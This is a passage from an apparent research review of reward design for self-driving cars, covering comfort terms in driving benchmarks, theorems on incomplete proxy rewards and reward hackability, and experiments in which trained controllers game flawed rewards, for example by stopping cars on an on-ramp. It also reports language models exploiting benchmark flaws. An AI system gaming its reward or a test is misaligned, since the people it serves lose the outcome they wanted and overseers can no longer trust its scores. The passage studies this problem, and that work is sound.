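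Most of the reviewed papers added their reward terms together without weights, so the choice of units affects how much each term counts relative to the others. A penalty equal to the deceleration, for example, is almost ten times larger in m/s² than in multiples of gravity. A 2018 paper by Li and Czarnecki avoided weights by ranking its objectives, with comfort last, after lane changes, safety and traffic rules. None of the rewards accounted for fuel or other running costs, although fuel use is far easier to measure than passengers' comfort.

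### Comfort in benchmark scores

Since then, researchers have increasingly used benchmark scores as rewards, so a benchmark's definition of comfort can become the one a car learns from. nuPlan tests driving programs in scenarios taken from recorded traffic. It gives each drive a comfort score of one, or zero if the drive breaks any of several limits on acceleration, jerk and turning (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). The paper calls the benchmark's scoring rule an initial proposal, tuned by hand.

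Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which documents the score of the related benchmark NAVSIM v2, lists these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Forward or backward jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |

*SimLingo* (2025) reports matching limits for a third benchmark, Bench2Drive, which took them from nuPlan. De Winkel and colleagues' scale rates an acceleration of little more than 2 m/s² as "terrible", but these benchmarks allow braking about twice as strong. The car that stops from 15 m/s could brake at 4 m/s² and still receive the full comfort score, as long as the braking built up gradually enough.

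The limits are so high because nobody derived them from passengers' ratings. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) traces the nuPlan thresholds to recordings of expert human drivers, which can show how hard experts brake but not whether passengers find it uncomfortable.

Comfort also has little weight in the scores. nuPlan combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, which makes comfort one eighth of the total. The original NAVSIM score, set out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), is

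(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

Comfort makes up a sixth of the NAVSIM score, but Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that only 0.14% of the evaluations in their tests failed on it. Gentle and rough drives therefore almost always get the same credit for comfort, so the score does almost nothing to steer a learning algorithm toward gentler driving.

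The original NAVSIM score also fails the check for missing attributes. It records whether a car drives in the correct direction but gives this a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of drives that matched closely in the scored respects, but one car in each pair travelled against the direction of traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

NAVSIM v2 multiplies the score by a factor for driving direction and splits comfort into two terms, which together make up a quarter of the weighted part. The first term applies limits like nuPlan's to the car's recent and planned motion joined together. The second, "extended comfort", checks whether successive plans are consistent with each other, so a car whose planned speed keeps changing from one plan to the next will fail even if each plan is smooth. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the limits for extended comfort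 as root mean squares of 0.7 m/s² for acceleration and 0.5 m/s³ for jerk.

The new extended comfort term in NAVSIM v2 is much more sensitive than the old comfort term. Zhu and colleagues found that the ReCogDrive planner's extended comfort score on recorded scenes was 0.76 when trained by imitation and 0.33 when trained by reinforcement learning. But the term measures the consistency of plans, which passengers notice only if the car's motion changes as a result. NAVSIM v2 also waives a penalty whenever the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, so human driving remains the standard.

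*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares twenty published methods on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of difficult situations, and finds that comfort falls as the overall driving score rises (r = −0.73). The most comfortable method was among the worst at driving. The paper attributes this to the scenarios, which often require an emergency stop or a sharp swerve, while the borrowed comfort limits describe ordinary driving. It therefore leaves comfort out of its main comparisons. This is reasonable, since the score would mislead readers, but it means the main results do not measure comfort.

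### Recent rewards

Comfort terms are easy to find in driving rewards from 2025 and 2026. But no one appears to have repeated the audit, so the share of papers that still omit comfort is unknown.

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) penalises jerk, scaled so that the penalty per step stays between 0 and 1, and subtracts 50 for a collision. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives comfort a weight of 0.15 and progress a weight of 0.9 in the reward it uses for planning. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the comfort-oriented reward subtracts the square of the jerk at each step and adds up to 1.5 for speed. If the jerk is in m/s³, a value of about 1.2 cancels the maximum speed reward for that step. This is a strict penalty on jerk, but it doesn't apply to steady braking, even at 8 m/s², because constant deceleration produces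 no jerk.

How a designer combines comfort with the other reward terms can matter as much as its weight. If comfort is added to the other terms, a parked car can earn it. *CaRL* (2025) describes this problem in a version of its reward that used nuPlan's 5:5:4:2 ratio. A stationary car could earn full marks for time to collision, speed and comfort, or 11 of the 16 points. Training overcame this problem because the simulated car started each drive at the speed of the recorded human driver and so could not avoid driving. *CaRL*'s standard reward instead multiplies progress by a comfort factor, so a car that makes no progress earns nothing for comfort.

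Some researchers still train without a comfort term. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) used a reward based on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. With no limits on its motion, the car exceeded the range of aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of its steps, mostly because of sideways jerk.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues left the reward unchanged and restricted the car's actions so that it could hardly leave a chosen range of acceleration and jerk. Violations almost disappeared, and the share of cars reaching their goal fell only from 98.7% to 96.9%. They describe this drop as small, but collisions rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, and to 2.3% with a tighter range based on the comfort of seated passengers. The unrestricted car had avoided some collisions through manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. A penalty in the reward would have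 let the car brake violently when the benefit outweighed the penalty, but the restriction prevents this even in an emergency, unless the designer sets a wider range.

The comfort terms in these examples score the car's motion without any evidence from its passengers, and they usually have a low weight. These are now bigger problems than omitting comfort altogether. The nuPlan and NAVSIM scores also have no term for fuel, vehicle wear or the comfort of people in other cars.

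The ranking error that Knox and colleagues found also persists. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds. It multiplies progress by several factors. Poor comfort can reduce the reward by at most half, and each of the other factors can reduce it by 90%. A chunk that contains a collision scores −5. If progress counts for about 1 per step, a chunk of good driving is worth up to 27.5 points. A car that drives well for one chunk and crashes in the next then scores about 22, while a parked car scores 0. The trained car may be more cautious than this implies, because training also applies penalties that are not part of the reward.

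## Why optimisation wears down what the reward omits

Most of the driving rewards described so far give comfort a low weight or none. One might expect an unscored attribute to stay roughly where it was while the car improves at everything else. Whether it does depends on what the improvements use up. In the stopping example, braking from 15 m/s costs v/(2a) seconds, so

time lost × deceleration = v/2 = 7.5 m/s.

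The car cannot reduce one of these without increasing the other, so any time it saves comes out of the passenger's comfort.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control (recounted in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The law doesn't explain when this happens or how bad it gets. The model in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives an answer for incomplete rewards.

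### A world with a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. The true objective is a utility U(s), which rises whenever any attribute rises. The physically possible states are those that satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering at least one other. Each attribute sᵢ also has a floor bᵢ.

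The controller's proxy utility Ũ rises with each of the J scored attributes and does not depend on the others. The controller changes the world gradually, and the only assumption about its path is that Ũ eventually approaches its highest possible value.

The idea comes from the economics of contracts. No employment contract covers every situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete in the same way, and that their gaps are therefore fundamental and not just the result of poor engineering.

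**Theorem 1.** If the state settles at some point s*, every omitted attribute ends at its floor:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted k.

Suppose the controller has settled on a state where comfort is above its floor. Lowering comfort slightly would free some of the budget, which the controller could use to increase a scored attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher Ũ, so the original state was not optimal. This argument holds however much people care about comfort and whichever learning algorithm the controller uses.

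The stopping car fits the model. Its attributes are a short delay and gentle braking, the equation above is the budget, and the tyres limit braking to 8 m/s², which sets the minimum gentleness. The reward depends only on the delay, so by Theorem 1 the car ends up braking at 8 m/s².

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, since the floor may be quite tolerable. Theorem 2 concerns how bad things can get. Consider the states that are possible and also have utility of at least u:

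{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Then for any level u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if the floor bₖ is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, then some incomplete proxy can rise to its maximum while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

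Compactness here means, loosely, that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u, so some state in the set must have the highest proxy score in that set. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the same swap is possible from that state, lowering the omitted attribute a little and raising a scored one. The swap raises the score, so the new state must lie outside the set, where utility is below u. The highest scores of all therefore belong to states that people would rate below u, and a controller that keeps raising its score ends up among them.

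Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of budget it uses:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The set is compact if three conditions hold. Utility and budget are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of budget. Finally, each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and tends to zero. Such diminishing returns are common. For example, each further increase in braking force saves less time than the one before.

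### A loss with a floor

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and each starts at 5, which uses the whole budget (4 × 5² = 100). If the designers score only revenue and engagement, equally weighted, the highest score comes from putting the entire budget into those two, at √50 ≈ 7.07 each.

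| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy gains 4.1 points and people lose 5.9. Further optimisation cannot make this worse, because both omitted attributes have already reached zero. (The paper presents its example as a case of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares stops rising with an attribute once the attribute is negative, so the unlimited loss in the theorem does not arise.)

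This start was already the best possible state, so utility could only fall. From (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, raising the first two attributes together while the other two shrink together first lifts utility to 20, when all four equal 5. Utility then drops to 14.1, while the proxy rises throughout. An engineer who compared the proxy with the true objective in the first half of this run would have seen both rise. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rises early, levels off and then falls.

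An incomplete reward can also leave people permanently better off. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 9.85), where utility is 12.85, the same optimisation ends at a utility of 14.1. Whether people lose overall depends on the starting utility and how low the floor is.

### A loss without one

Let s stand for speed and c for comfort, both measured from what the passenger is used to, so that a negative value means worse than usual. Let utility be s + c and the budget be

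eˢ + eᶜ ≤ 2.

The ride starts at (0, 0), and the reward depends only on speed. The last column shows how much comfort is lost per unit of speed for the next small gain in speed.

| Speed | Comfort | Utility | Comfort lost per unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | −1.73 | −1.13 | 10 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 | 317 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 | about 6,800 |

As speed approaches its unreachable upper bound, ln 2 ≈ 0.6931, comfort falls without limit. A controller that stopped at 0.60 would have 87% of the available speed and avoid almost all of the loss of comfort.

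The sensitivity condition does not cover this example, because at very low comfort an extra unit of comfort uses almost no budget. The set in Theorem 2 is still compact. Neither attribute can exceed 0.693, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be lower than u − 0.693. B is also easy to find. If comfort has a floor b far below zero, the ride ends with a utility of about b + 0.693, so utility falls to −10 only if the floor is about −10.7 or lower.

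Tyre grip limits how uncomfortable a single stop can be for a real passenger. Suppose the passenger would accept 1.875 seconds of extra delay for each 1 m/s² reduction in deceleration. The combined penalty for delay and harshness, in seconds, is then 7.5/a + 1.875a, where a is the deceleration in m/s². The penalty is lowest at 2 m/s², at 7.5 seconds, and about twice as high, at 15.9 seconds, at the grip limit of 8 m/s². Nothing else protects the passenger from harsh braking, so tyres with double the grip would make the ride worse by letting the car brake at 16 m/s², which raises the penalty to 30.5 seconds.

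### When an omitted factor survives

Theorem 1 assumes that an omitted attribute competes with the scored ones. The volume of the car's spoken announcements doesn't affect trip time, so optimisation neither pushes it up nor keeps it bearable, and training may leave it at any level. Some attributes even help each other. A penalty on energy use will probably make a car accelerate and brake more gently, which makes the ride somewhat more comfortable even though comfort isn't scored.

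The guarantee of a loss also disappears if people would always give up comfort for speed. Suppose utility is 10s + c, where s is speed and c is comfort, and the budget is s + c ≤ 0. Each extra unit of speed then lowers comfort by one unit but is worth ten units of comfort, so utility keeps rising however far comfort falls, and the set in Theorem 2 is not compact. It is hard to believe that people would always accept this trade, but they may over the small range in which a car varies its driving.

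Stopping early also works if somebody knows when to stop. The run from (1, 1, 7, 7) should stop when all four attributes equal 5, but that point cannot be identified from the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose other remedies, which are to keep the controller from changing the omitted attributes and to let people revise the proxy during the run.

### Choosing the largest errors

A proxy can fail even if nothing competes for a budget. Any score contains some error, and a search for the highest score tends to find the cases where error inflates the score most. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the result depends on how heavy the error's tail is, meaning how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the true goal. As the tail gets heavier, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, and further optimisation becomes useless.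 If the tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

A model that predicts comfort from the car's motion may be slightly wrong about ordinary braking but greatly overestimate the comfort of some unusual sequence of movements. Its average error on recorded drives would look acceptable, but a policy trained on its predictions would be rewarded for finding that sequence.

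### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Perhaps a careful designer could leave things out safely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no two policies allow this, the rewards are unhackable.

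Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, at least if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Omissions do no harm here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

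The two-room proxy, which looked safe, is hackable if the robot can choose its actions at random. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic with probability one half raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues show that almost any proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the available policies include an open set (roughly, if the designer can adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction), two unhackable rewards must either rank all the policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same return. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Each reward therefore points in one direction in the space of visit counts, and unless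 two rewards point in the same direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies within a small margin of the best proxy score does not help, since those contain an open set too.

When the list of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in the proof and closed it by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. In the stopping example, if the car can brake only at 1 or 2 m/s², a reward for stopping quickly alone cannot be hacked, because the passenger also prefers 2 m/s², which has a cost of 7.5, to 1 m/s², which has a cost of 9.4. Adding 8 m/s² to the list makes the reward hackable.

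Rothenhäusler and colleagues kept their simulated car within a range of acceleration and jerk, but it could still combine the remaining actions in endless ways. Limiting its actions did not reduce its policies to a finite list, so the theorem still applies. The restriction limits how much harm a flawed reward can do, but it does not make the reward safe to optimise.

The 2026 paper also extends the idea to simulators. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy ranks above another in simulation but below it in reality, and shows that on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulated and real rankings agree completely. A car trained in an imperfect simulator could therefore learn the wrong behaviour even with a perfect reward for comfort.

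Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any reversed pair, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle do more good by solving climate change. That possibility counts against its reward, even though no one expects the robot to learn how to do it.

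*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. It counts as hackable only if the policy with the best proxy score does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Ignoring the correlation requirement, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² fails this test against a driver who brakes at 2 m/s², but passes against a timid driver who brakes at 0.4 m/s², at a cost of 19.5. The test seems right for checking whether training made things worse, though the passenger might still want something better than either.

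### Rewarding a step on the way

The problems so far come from what the reward leaves out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) instead studies a reward that adds a bonus for a step on the way to the goal.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to a middle state, which has a reward of −1. Moving on from there takes it to the goal, which has a reward of M, and the agent then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the middle state for any number of steps.

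Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The best policy always moves and earns

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) ≈ 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives +1 for the middle state instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. The agent gets a proxy reward of about 0.21 per step if it moves on and 1 per step if it stays, so it stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

A much smaller mistake is enough. Write V for the value of a state, the reward that the best policy can expect from there onward, relative to its average. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

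(1 − β) × reward + β × V

for some β above zero. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.06 already traps the agent. Their theorem is that any fixed β, however small, produces the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough.

Such mixtures arise easily when a reward is learned from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of driving may prefer the one that ends closer to the destination because they expect the car to arrive soon afterwards. The usual learning method assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people look ahead like this, the method can learn the value instead of the reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons of single steps that link all the states. A car trained with this value as its reward might stop near the destination, because it would keep receiving reward for being close.

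A task is vulnerable when states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in states with low reward but high value. Arriving at a destination fits this description much better than braking does. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only their three states, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. A company would also notice a taxi that never arrived. The researchers grant that a developer would fix such a fault, but point out that the next one would need its own fix.

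### A very capable optimiser

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most ambitious claim, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy reward must contain to avoid catastrophe. In their setting, the reward is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, and the agent knows its environment fully and finds the policy with the best proxy score.

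A catastrophe is an expected result below a threshold v, which lies between two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of skilfully optimising a reward chosen with no such information, and is presumed to be far worse.

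Let q be the expected true reward from optimising the uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D(v, q) bits

of information about the true reward. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be attainable. Identifying one safe outcome is therefore not enough, and the proxy needs a long list of alternatives.

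The size of the bound depends on its inputs. With v = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome, a full record of everything a coding agent will observe, takes terabytes to specify, and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. For the bound to be that large, safe outcomes would have to be extraordinarily rare.

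The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about another. A second version lets outcomes within a group share the same reward but keeps the groups independent, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the list would stay about as long. Independence is a poor assumption for a car, because a passenger who dislikes braking at 4 m/s² will almost certainly dislike braking at 4.1. The harmless baseline doesn't suit driving either, because random steering at 100 km/h can kill people, whereas a humanoid robot with random controls just falls over.

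Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and show that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than those policies, provided the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. The theorem shows that a suitable level exists but doesn't give the designer a way to find it.

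### From theorems to forecasts

These results do not give the probability that a particular car will drive badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses proxies in general, notes that the known mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the true goal. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

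Real training never reaches the optimum that the budget model assumes, which probably explains why many carelessly designed rewards have produced acceptable driving, but this is weak protection. In the recommender example, utility falls from the first step if the start is already good, and a better algorithm would optimise further. Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't require an optimum either. They chose it because the results of training are hard to predict, and a sudden improvement in the proxy can come with completely different behaviour.

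Engineers also change their rewards when something goes wrong, whereas the theorems about lasting loss concern a reward that never changes. Marklund and colleagues (2026) agree that designers can typically patch a particular fault once they find it, and that most known cases of reward hacking were benign. This is more reassuring for collisions than for comfort, because comfort, if the reward omits it, may stay at its minimum for a long time before a passenger complains.

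Companies often freeze a policy after training, so it no longer optimises anything explicitly. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. Freezing prevents further optimisation of the proxy, but a car that learned to brake at 8 m/s² will keep doing so. How far optimisation goes before the freeze is an empirical question. In experiments, the true objective has collapsed under some proxies but not others.

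## Experiments with controllers trained on the wrong measure

To study how training on a proxy reward affects performance on the true objective, researchers need cases where they can measure both. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built such cases in simulation. For each task, they wrote one formula for what the controller should achieve, the "true reward", and deliberately flawed ones to serve as proxies. They trained controllers on the proxies alone, then scored them with the true reward.

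### Nine planted mistakes

Pan and colleagues used four simulators. In the first, a few self-driving cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. In the second, the controller decides how strict a town's Covid-19 restrictions should be. The third simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin, and the fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

The proxies contain three kinds of error. A proxy with the wrong weights scores the right attributes but counts some of them too little. A proxy with the wrong concept (an "ontological" error) uses a different quantity to represent the goal, such as average speed instead of travel time. A proxy with too narrow a scope measures the right thing in only some places or at some times. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

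The table shows whether the true reward fell as controllers became more capable, and whether it fell suddenly.

| Simulator | What the proxy got wrong | Kind of error | True reward fell | Suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
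| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Too small a penalty on illness | Weights | No | No |
| Covid-19 | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies did damage. This is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because the researchers chose the mistakes.

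The first row is the closest to passenger comfort, and it shows no damage. That is mildly reassuring for a designer who includes a comfort term but gets its weight somewhat wrong. It is less reassuring for a designer who omits the term, because the proxy in that row still penalised acceleration. Hard acceleration also probably saves little time in dense traffic, so the controller had less to gain from it than the stopping car gains from hard braking.

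### Blocking the on-ramp

The best-known of these cases is set where an on-ramp joins a highway. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a version in which one controller sets the acceleration of a fleet of self-driving cars on the ramp, using ten numbers at each of 300 time steps. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving.

The researchers wanted short commutes for everyone, including the people on the ramp, but they scored the controller on the average speed of all the cars. This is a sensible choice for ordinary traffic. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes under human-like driving.

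Controllers with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp and kept them there, so the highway traffic never had to slow down for them. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

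Invented numbers show how the two measures can diverge. Suppose 95 cars are on the highway and 5 are on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the ramp cars merge, all the cars travel at 18 m/s. If they stop on the ramp, the highway cars travel at 20 m/s.

| | Average speed | Average time, 300 s run | Average time, 600 s run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp cars merge | 18 m/s | 56 s | 56 s |
| Ramp cars stop | 19 m/s | 62.5 s | 77.5 s |

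A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing. A car that never arrives counts here as travelling for the whole run. With these speeds, blocking the ramp raises the average speed whenever fewer than one car in ten has to stop.

The proxy gave the ramp passengers' speeds the same weight as everyone else's, but it combined the speeds in the wrong way. A designer who checked only for missing attributes, the simplest check in Knox and colleagues' audit, could easily have approved this reward.

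### More capable, then suddenly worse

Pan and colleagues varied the capability of controllers by changing their network size, training length, action precision and observation quality. More capable controllers often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. The paper shows these trends mainly as curves and gives few exact numbers.

On some of the curves, the true reward drops sharply at a threshold of capability where the controller's behaviour also changes in kind. Pan and colleagues call this threshold a "phase transition". On the ramp, the change is from merging to refusing to merge. In the Covid-19 simulator, with political cost ignored, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was good, but it meant restricting people before there were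 clear signs of infection.

The change may be sudden because the strategies in between are bad. A car that creeps onto a highway may disrupt more traffic than one that joins at speed or stays on the ramp. Training would then favour merging until the controller could find and carry out the strategy of staying on the ramp, at which point the controller would switch completely.

Phase transitions make testing harder. An engineer who trained three small networks and saw the true reward hold steady would have no warning that it could drop in a fourth, larger one. Pan and colleagues therefore propose a separate task of detecting when a new policy behaves abnormally compared with a trusted one, and offer several baseline detectors.

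A wrong measure may be easier to catch in braking. The trade-off in the stopping example is gradual, so better training would probably make the car uncomfortable little by little. If asked, passengers might report the trend before braking reached the limit of the tyres.

Four of the nine proxies showed no fall, so these results do not establish a general rule that bigger controllers do more harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, does not infer a general effect of scale from differences in reward hacking between models. This is sensible because such models usually differ in much besides size. Pan and colleagues have the stronger design because they changed one capability at a time. The survey does report one close comparison, on a benchmark of tool use, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version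 tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models.

### The same simulators, with numbers

Laidlaw and colleagues reran experiments in three of the four simulators and added two tasks. They published the numerical results that the earlier curves lack. For each task, they built a reference policy, such as an imitation of ordinary human driving, and compared its true reward with that of a controller trained only on the proxy. They also trained a controller on the true reward.

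One of the added tasks is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Because the reward scales differ, the last column shows the loss in true reward from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the true reward. Both are measured from the reference policy.

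| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Covid-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |

In every task, the controller trained on the proxy did worse than the policy it should have improved on. In traffic, training on the wrong measure worsened performance by about forty times as much as training on the right one improved it. Part of this difference may arise because a car stuck on the ramp keeps adding commute time until the simulation ends. The Covid-19 result varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 6.86).

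All the proxies had looked reasonable before training. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in the situations each reference policy encounters, and it was positive every time. The correlation broke down once training took the controller into situations the reference policy rarely encountered. Human drivers, for example, hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) develop a more cautious training method and explain that a correlation measured in familiar situations places no limit on how bad the true reward can be in situations the reference policy never visits.

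*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives little evidence that a controller which starts out driving like a person will go on doing so. In its traffic, insulin and Covid-19 experiments, every controller began as a copy of the reference policy, but training on the original proxy still led to the blocked ramp in traffic and equivalent failures in the other two. The tomato robot exploited the sprinkler only when training began from random settings, so the starting point can matter in a simple task.

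In the same paper, the researchers corrected each proxy with simulated feedback, then trained the controllers for longer than they had while making the corrections. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and Covid-19 tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. A proxy that passes its tests at one level of optimisation can therefore fail at a higher one.

These reruns confirm that the original effect is large and repeatable. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because the researchers reused tasks already known to go wrong. They are also not fully independent, since the 2025 paper builds largely on Laidlaw and colleagues' code.

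### Mistakes nobody planted

Evidence from ordinary engineering is scarcer and usually less tidy. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated road users whose behaviour researchers can steer, for example towards greater speed or safety. An early version achieved an inflated score for speed control by suppressing motion, and most of the steered vehicles stalled. The paper reports this as a design fault, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate.

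The researchers found the fault by looking at how the vehicles moved as well as the score. They made a similar check on safety for the main version, because a vehicle can look safe just by going slowly. When they steered vehicles towards safety, the share that stalled rose by only 0.9 percentage points, and the vehicles kept 97.9% of the speed in the recorded data. The researchers conclude that the higher safety score reflects defensive driving, such as keeping a distance and giving way. The two speed measurements support this conclusion, but they rule out only one other explanation, that the vehicles looked safe because they slowed down.

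The closest evidence on comfort itself comes from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, whose car drove harshly after it was trained without a comfort term. They left the term out on purpose, but many designers have omitted it for ordinary reasons, so the case is less artificial than one where the proxy was chosen to fail.

### The true reward is also a formula

In all these simulations, researchers wrote the true reward as well as the proxy. In the insulin task, their choice of true reward determined which measure counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues trained the controller to reduce the patient's health risk and took the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on cost and took health as the true reward. Both found that the controller did poorly on the true reward.

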